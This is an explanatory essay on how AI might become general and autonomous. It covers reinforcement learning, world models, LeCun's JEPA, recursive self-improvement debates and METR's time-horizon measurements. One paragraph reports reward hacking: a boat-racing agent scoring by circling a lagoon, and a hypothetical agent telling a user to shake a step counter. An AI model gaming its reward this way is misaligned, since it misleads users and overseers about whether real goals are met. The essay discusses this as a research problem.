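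By 2026 the large laboratories still treated scale as essential but differed on whether it was enough. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that computation and broad, plentiful data matter far more than clever techniques. He added that reinforcement learning was now showing the same regular gains as text prediction. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, for example in learning continually and from few examples.

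## Learning by acting and being rewarded

A language model learns mostly from records of what people have already done. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, think those records limit any machine that only imitates them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but existing text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. A model trained on the writing of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and more text from the same period would not correct it. People corrected such beliefs by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same. Autonomy also requires this, because an agent that cannot learn from its own results will need help whenever its work differs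 from its training.

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform the people it imitates. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a network that favours their most common moves can avoid many of those mistakes, but not the ones that nearly all the players share.

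### Actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which includes everything else, even the agent's own body. At each step, as Silver (2015) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives the current state and a reward, and then acts. The agent tries to maximise its discounted return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

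Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a kitchen robot has three steps to clean a counter, and its reward measures how much cleaner the counter gets.

| Plan | Rewards | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe with a dry cloth | 2, 2, 2 | 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Fetch soap, then wash | 0, 1, 6 | 0 + 0.9 + 4.86 = 5.76 | 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |

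With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching soap is the better plan even though it earns no reward at first, but with 0.5 the robot should use the dry cloth.

A robot that does not know these numbers can estimate them with temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton published in 1988. Suppose it values fetching soap at 4. It fetches the soap, receives no reward, and reaches a state that it values at 6.4. That suggests fetching soap is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76, so the robot raises its estimate part of the way from 4 to 5.76. Over many attempts, its estimates for early actions come to reflect the value of the clean counter they make possible.

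### Reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities associated with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen might learn to follow conversations because they help it predict the next mess. Even a trivial reward might be enough. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble could increase its score by studying the tides, inventing tools or founding a company.

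On this view, a rich environment also forces an agent to learn. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while someone born on the savannah needs to know about lions. No agent can store the knowledge for every life it might lead, so it has to learn what its own life requires.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents will in practice acquire these abilities if placed in a rich enough environment. AIXI is an ideal reward-seeker of this kind, but no computer can run it. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about agents that computers can run, or how much experience such agents would need to learn these abilities.

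In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that its supporters assert it without specific evidence. The hypothesis is close to true by definition, since an agent that maximises reward must have whatever abilities its environment demands. The conjecture about learning has more content and could be false. An agent might find an easy source of moderate reward and never improve. A pebble collector, for example, might walk up and down one beach forever. Squirrels and people have lived in the same world and needed food, but only people learned to write. The design of the learner must therefore matter a great deal, and the hypothesis does not specify it.

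### From short tasks to streams of experience

Most language models carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton say an agent that learns by acting and being rewarded would need one continuous stream of experience that lasts for years. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice according to the results.

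They also want rewards to come from an action's consequences instead of from an expert's opinion beforehand. An agent can learn that a strange cake recipe tastes good if people eat the cake and report what they thought, but not if a judge scores the recipe just by reading it. The agent wouldn't have to reason in human language, because trial and error might lead it to a more efficient way to think.

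Sutton's own design, called OaK, for "options and knowledge", adds a way for an agent to form subgoals. He presented it in 2025 as a cycle:

1. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as having soap in its hand.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about without sacrificing too much ordinary reward.
3. By trial and error, it learns a way of behaving that completes the subtask. Sutton calls this an option.
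4. It learns what usually follows from the option, including where it leads and how much reward it brings.
5. It uses this knowledge to plan in large steps, such as "fetch soap, then wash", instead of thousands of small movements.

The agent keeps the features that lead to useful plans and replaces the others. People still choose the ultimate reward, so the agent would be autonomous in the engineer's sense but not in Kant's.

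### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

OaK requires a network that never stops learning, which ordinary networks do badly. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to single digits. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to do the earlier sums. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the current error, even if older knowledge depends on them.

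Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network's. They largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to new random weights.

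Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments mainly tested whether networks could keep learning new tasks, not whether they remembered old ones, so they do not establish that. Resetting little-used units might erase knowledge that the agent rarely needs. Until someone shows a cure working in a large system, forgetting remains one of the best reasons to doubt that current methods can produce an agent that works alone for years.

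### Self-play and checkable problems

The best-known success of learning from experience is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no examples of human play. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. A network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search used these estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

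AlphaZero shows that a learner can far surpass people without copying them, but it did so in board games, which have exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton admit that such agents did not move from simulations to open-ended problems, and that later systems got their breadth from human text.

Developers have since combined the two approaches. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks every step. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although people first had to translate the problems into formal language. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning to a language model without first showing it any worked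 solutions. The rewards came mainly from automatic checks of the answers. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71% on the olympiad qualifying exam that OpenAI had used to test o1, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps.

Training with rewards might create new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared language models before and after such training. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems.

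Suppose the original model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the rate for A to 60% but lowers it to zero for B. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 1.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result the same year by training a small model for longer on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some types of problem that it had failed in every attempt before the training. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on how long the training lasts and how much it makes the model explore.

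The distinction also matters less for autonomy than it may seem, because an agent working alone can't submit 256 answers and let someone else choose the right one. Turning a rare success into a dependable skill is therefore a large gain. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results from 2026, including a proposed machine-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum speed-ups, but these examples don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

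Silver wants to rely much less on human data. He compares it to fossil fuel, a useful shortcut that will run out, and compares self-taught systems to renewable energy. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that by April the company had raised $1.1 billion without an established product. A photograph in Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) includes Junhyuk Oh, whose team at DeepMind used a computer to discover a new reinforcement learning rule. To succeed, the company will have to match the breadth that other systems gained from human text.

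### Where the reward comes from

Games come with a score, but nobody can directly measure whether an agent has run a hospital well. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second network to turn a user's request into a reward. If someone asks to get fitter, for instance, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would use those reports to adjust the reward.

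Like the evolutionary searches that exploited mistakes in their tests, reinforcement learning agents often find loopholes in their rewards. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Similarly, an agent rewarded for the steps recorded by its user's step counter could advise the user to shake the counter.

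Silver and Sutton reply that user feedback would let people gradually correct a bad reward, as they do when they see someone gaming a target, though they admit that this guarantees nothing. The correction also depends on users noticing the problem in time, which is least likely when an agent works alone for months, as the predictions about autonomy require.

Another objection is that one number cannot express everything that matters. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue for agents that keep a separate score for each objective. If a delivery robot's reward simply adds points for speed and subtracts points for accidents, enough speed can always make up for an accident. Silver and colleagues answer that a single number can represent many kinds of trade-off, including an aversion to risk.

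In 2021, David Abel and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot visits two rooms and may turn either way, as long as it always turns the same way. A reward based only on the current room and turn must make left and right equally good in each room, so it cannot penalise a robot that turns left in one and right in the other. A reward that also depends on the previous turn solves the problem, so the limit does not apply to all single-number rewards, but it shows how easily a reward can fail to express a simple wish.

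### The slowness of real experience

AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. Those games would have taken about 5,000 years if played one at a time, at an hour each. Agents in the physical world can't speed up time, and their mistakes can break things. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials can't be rushed, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

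An agent can learn faster if it has a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, because it can practise inside the model. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues used this method to train a four-legged robot without a simulator. After about an hour of real movement, the robot could roll off its back, stand up and walk. Silver and Sutton also recommend world models. But Sutton and Javed hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. On this view, an agent's model will always contain errors that only further experience can correct.

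### Predicting before acting

Yann LeCun gives rewards a much smaller role. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to found AMI Labs because he considers language models a dead end. He expects machines to learn mainly by watching, as infants do before they can act effectively. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict one's observations as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. A chess game yields one reward, while a few seconds of video contain millions of numbers to predict.

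LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes. That adds up to about 10^14 bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. The comparison exaggerates how much the child has to learn from, because one moment looks much like the next. LeCun replies that this repetition makes prediction possible.

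In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed JEPA, an architecture that does not have to predict every pixel. One network turns an image or video clip into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a hidden or later part. The system can then ignore details it cannot predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and keep fairly predictable ones, such as the path of a passing car. Training needs a safeguard, because the first network could otherwise make every prediction correct by giving every image the same list.

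To act, the machine would imagine several sequences of actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In 2025 Meta researchers trained a model of this type, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. Using the model, a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory picked up and moved new objects in 65–80% of attempts. This is good evidence that watching reduces the amount of acting a learner needs, although moving objects is much simpler than running a household.

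AMI Labs started in 2026 with $1.03 billion but no product or research of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In May, LeCun and two colleagues proved that one version of JEPA can recover the real variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed. The proof requires those variables to follow a bell curve and the data to cover the possible states evenly, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). In tests with a simulated two-jointed arm, the system's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than 50% when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal.

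That result gives LeCun a reason to have machines learn a model of the world before they pursue rewards, because a goal-seeking agent keeps to a narrow part of the world. Sutton's supporters can answer that a good agent also explores, whereas a machine that only watches never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, however its designers trained it. The term "world model" needed a precise definition because people use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In the theorem, it means an estimate of the probability of reaching each next state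 from a given state and action.

The proof recovers these probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must press one of two buttons to bet on whether the door will open more than 20 times. Then someone repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 20. If a competent agent switches its bet at around 30, the lever must work about 30% of the time. The agent's choices contain this information even if its designers never built a model into it.

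For an agent that can handle goals with up to n subgoals, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have a model accurate to within about 2.2 points if it can handle 10,001 subgoals. An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model.

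The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the environment's rules never change;
- the agent can see the whole state;
- the agent never chooses at random;
- the limit on its failure rate holds for every goal the proof uses.

The real world violates most of these assumptions. However, in a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and to agents that sometimes choose at random but whose failure rate is below one half.

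The theorem does not settle the dispute between LeCun and Sutton's school, because an agent could acquire its model by watching, by acting or by both. It also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many goals on request, so it supports *Reward is enough* only if pursuing one reward in a rich environment requires similar flexibility.

It does make general autonomy harder to achieve, because training an agent for a wide range of long tasks must be at least as hard as learning how the relevant part of the world works. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn this in advance, the agent will have to learn some of it while it works, no faster than the results of its actions arrive.

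## Why a learner would pass the human level

A machine that learned as well as a person might stay at that level, but some people expect it to go further, for two separate reasons. First, software has practical advantages over a brain, because operators can run it faster, copy it with everything it has learned, and pool what the copies learn. Second, AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Most critics attack recursive self-improvement, but someone who rejects it can still expect speed and copying to carry machines past people.

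### Speed, copying and shared experience

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve:

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models can take in several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | More computing power allows faster thinking, or many lines of thought at once |
| Memory | A system can memorise large parts of the internet and keep far more in mind than a person can |
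| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running |
| Exact copying | Operators can back up a system and run as many copies as their hardware allows |
| Shared experience | Copies can exchange raw experience, or the weight changes that result from it |

Any trained program could be copied, just as Hanson's emulated engineers could, and copying matters most for skills that take a long time to acquire. A firm with one program that could do a tax lawyer's job could run a hundred copies, stop them after the tax deadline and restart them a year later with no loss of skill.

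Shared experience shortens training. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each spend a day on different cases, and the developers average the resulting changes to the weights. By the next morning, every copy could benefit from 1,000 days (nearly three years) of work. The gain is smaller if the cases resemble one another. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a record of another agent's actions may not contain enough information for a learner to work out what its own actions would cause.

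Exact copies could also make an agent more autonomous on long tasks, where small errors add up. Suppose an agent gets each step of a hundred-step task right 99% of the time. It will probably fail if it can't correct its errors. But if its operators check its work reliably every ten steps and save a copy of its state when they find no errors, the agent can return to the last saved copy after an error and try again. If each attempt is independent, it will finish after about 111 steps on average, including the repeated ones. The method fails if the check misses an error or if the error has effects the agent can't undo, such as a sent email.

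Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. More capable systems may need much more computation, which would offset some of the saving.

For these reasons they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least counting groups of AI systems working together. They expect diminishing returns or a shortage of effective compute to set the limit, and neither has any obvious connection to what one person can do. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence.

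Whether greater speed and more copies amount to greater intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a program that thought like an average person but a thousand times faster would be no more intelligent than that person. Copies of one system have the same blind spots. Human organisations gain from having diverse specialists as well as from working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far near-identical copies can gain in these ways. Copies would at least communicate better than people do. An AI chief executive could talk with every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

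One of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, gives a reason why a single system might still level off near the human level. He argues that current models recombine concepts people have already put into words, and that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on science from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, many fast copies could still achieve far more than a person, but they would work with human concepts. His argument is stronger against systems that learn mainly from text than against those that learn from experience, since AlphaZero found strong play without any human games, although its developers gave it the rules.

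Physical processes set another limit. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a slow reaction to finish. Speed and copying therefore help most in work such as programming and mathematics, and least where each lesson requires a long experiment.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

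Chalmers breaks the argument into premises that someone can accept or reject separately:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence.

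Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A war could stop them, or people or machines could decide not to continue. Chalmers thinks such a decision is the most likely obstacle. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his version is much more cautious than that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

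Getting from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person requires only what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The machines do not have to improve themselves. Biological reproduction creates human intelligence, but parents cannot easily make it produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. A general learner that reached the human level could therefore probably be improved beyond it, unless these improvements happened to stop working at exactly that point.

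Reaching superintelligence depends on a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence would pass a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. But if the gain started at 10% and halved with each generation, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

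Chalmers answers that 10% more intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that produce an even larger gain in the next generation. For example, he thinks Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing comparable. Chalmers adds that even if returns did diminish, a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

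Ray Solomonoff described a separate idea, the "speed explosion", in 1985. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster machines. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings would fit into four years, although the laws of physics would stop the process well before then.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity comparable across people and machines. Chalmers replies that the argument can use a narrower ability, such as programming, if better programmers can create programs that are even better at programming. But a system might keep getting better at writing AI software without getting better at running a hospital or negotiating a peace. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would improve together, partly because a better designer could build other systems with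 the missing ones, but he accepts that this is an open question.

### The Gödel machine and less formal kinds of self-improvement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine designed to improve itself with no risk of making itself worse, provided its assumptions are true. It starts with one program that tries to solve problems in its environment and another that searches for mathematical proofs. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and the reward it should maximise.

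The machine searches for a proof that replacing its current code immediately will lead to more expected reward than leaving it alone. When it finds one, it makes the change, which may include rewriting the proof search. If it left the code alone, it could keep searching and perhaps find something better, so the proof has to show that the change is worth more than that chance. This prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement now that would make it miss a larger one later.

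The requirement for proof is also the design's main weakness. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, so the machine would have to ignore some useful changes even with unlimited time. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber shows that the idea of a program that completely rewrites itself is consistent, but his theorem doesn't show how often the machine would find useful proofs.

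Practical systems replace proofs with tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could contribute to its own improvement:

- **Better designs.** AI can improve the algorithms, code and chips behind its successors. AlphaEvolve did this on a small scale when it sped up the training of Google's models.
- **Better data.** AI can produce proofs, programs and solved problems from which later systems learn.
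- **Division of labour.** Specialised systems can do more with the same resources and use the savings to support more specialists. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming.

All three need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. This becomes harder as systems surpass the people who judge them, and Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or go wrong if evaluation methods do not keep up.

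### When growth runs away and when it fades

Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of self-improvement as a simple ratio in 2014. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives it as

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of research effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence, or the difficulty of the problem. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that effort is proportional to their intelligence, I, and that difficulty is proportional to I^q. Then

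dI/dt = c · I / I^q = c · I^(1−q)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of intelligence takes 2^q times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, the possibilities include:

| Each time intelligence doubles, difficulty… | …and the speed of progress… | Length of successive doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves (q = −1) | quadruples | 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | just under 2 years |
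| stays the same (q = 0) | doubles | 1, 1, 1 … | 10 years |
| rises by 41% (q = 0.5) | rises by 41% | 1, 1.4, 2 … | 75 years |
| doubles (q = 1) | stays the same | 1, 2, 4 … | 1,023 years |

At the threshold, doubling intelligence exactly doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential, with a steady doubling time. Above the threshold, each doubling takes less time than the last (hyperbolic growth), and in the first row an infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. Below the threshold, intelligence keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

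Research can get harder without slowing growth if research effort increases faster than difficulty. For example, if intelligence doubled, each AI researcher might be twice as productive, and there might be enough savings to run twice as many. Research effort would then quadruple, so growth would still be exponential even if difficulty doubled.

The equation leaves out the upper limit that real growth usually meets. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead. The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers points out that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, as when steady doubling becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

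### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then accelerate through several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual prediction needs very strong evidence.

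Bostrom's evidence was that the capacity of computer systems had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress was getting easier. An earlier version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) rejects both parts of that claim. The number of transistors on leading chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either, because keeping up the pace of chip improvement took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

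That increase in effort illustrates a general objection, that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, but argue that AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. Operators might run about twenty times as many copies within hours by diverting hardware from other work. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast as effective compute has recently, it would rise 18-fold in little more than a year. Research effort in the chip industry took from 1971 to 2014 to grow by the same factor, or about 7% a year. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problem, so replacing the researchers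 cannot remove it. That is true, but under the growth equation, progress can continue as research gets harder if effort rises fast enough. Nobody knows how quickly AI research will get harder, and the chip industry's past may be a poor guide.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the process would become only ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and supplying electricity are all hard to speed up suddenly. Genewein and colleagues agree that AI researchers would have to wait for experiments and new chips, though better researchers might need fewer experiments. With a tenfold speed-up, a decade of research would still take only a year, so bottlenecks are a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion than to progress past the human level.

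Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, in areas such as chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. The chess example is weaker than it looks because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that grows exponentially, and time horizons have done so for several years. But a system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as intelligent, and neither chess ratings nor time horizons directly show how much better a system has become at designing AI.

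His objection to Chalmers's example of Turing is more persuasive. One episode from the start of computing, when many discoveries were still easy, cannot show that returns will remain high for dozens of generations. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example therefore gives little support to the claim that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

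The economist Robin Hanson raised a historical objection in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Yet these tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

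Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a project's output becomes an input to further work. Unlike a better computer mouse, which leaves its user's brain unchanged, an AI that is better at research can do the next round of research itself. This difference is important, but Hanson's point about small insights still makes it less likely that one isolated system would suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could supply many of those insights, and progress could then accelerate across the whole field without any single project pulling ahead.

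### AI systems doing AI research

AI already contributes to its own development. Genewein and colleagues point to programs that search for better network designs, tune the settings used in training and help engineers design chips. Current systems also help researchers program faster. Genewein and colleagues consider these feedback loops weak because people still take part in them, and they write that the automation of AI research has only just begun. It is therefore too early to tell when obstacles will slow this automation.

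Automating part of research has a limited effect on its pace. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest continued at its old speed, research would be only 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up much of the rest.

The share of the work that AI does would be a poor guide to its autonomy as a researcher. Agents might be able to write the code and run the experiments for a project before they could reliably produce results that experts accept. People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and their speed would limit the pace of research.

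Early measurements may not show whether AI research will speed up or slow down. Suppose research effort grows by 50% a year. If the effort needed for each advance grows by 45% a year, advances come about 3% faster after one year and 40% faster after ten. If it grows by 55%, they come about 3% slower after one year and 28% slower after ten. These two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year. Genewein and colleagues propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from early data when self-improvement will level off, but there are no earlier cases to fit them to.

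## What measurements of AI systems show about generality and autonomy

Tests of existing systems show how far machine learners have come, but they are less useful for explaining why. The best-known measurements of autonomy come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

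### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has a reliable time for a task, experts usually estimate one. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

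METR next fits a curve to each system's results. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of a task, p is the predicted chance of success, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

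For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6 and predicted success rates of 81% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of only about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors, as it explains in a January note on the limits of the method (METR, 2026). The tests are therefore worst at measuring high reliability, which an agent needs to work unsupervised.

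| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

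The 50% figures for 2025 predate a correction that METR made in March 2026, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Growth, and the limit of the test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170, and the doubling time depended heavily on the starting date (METR 2026). It was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Horizons would grow about 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

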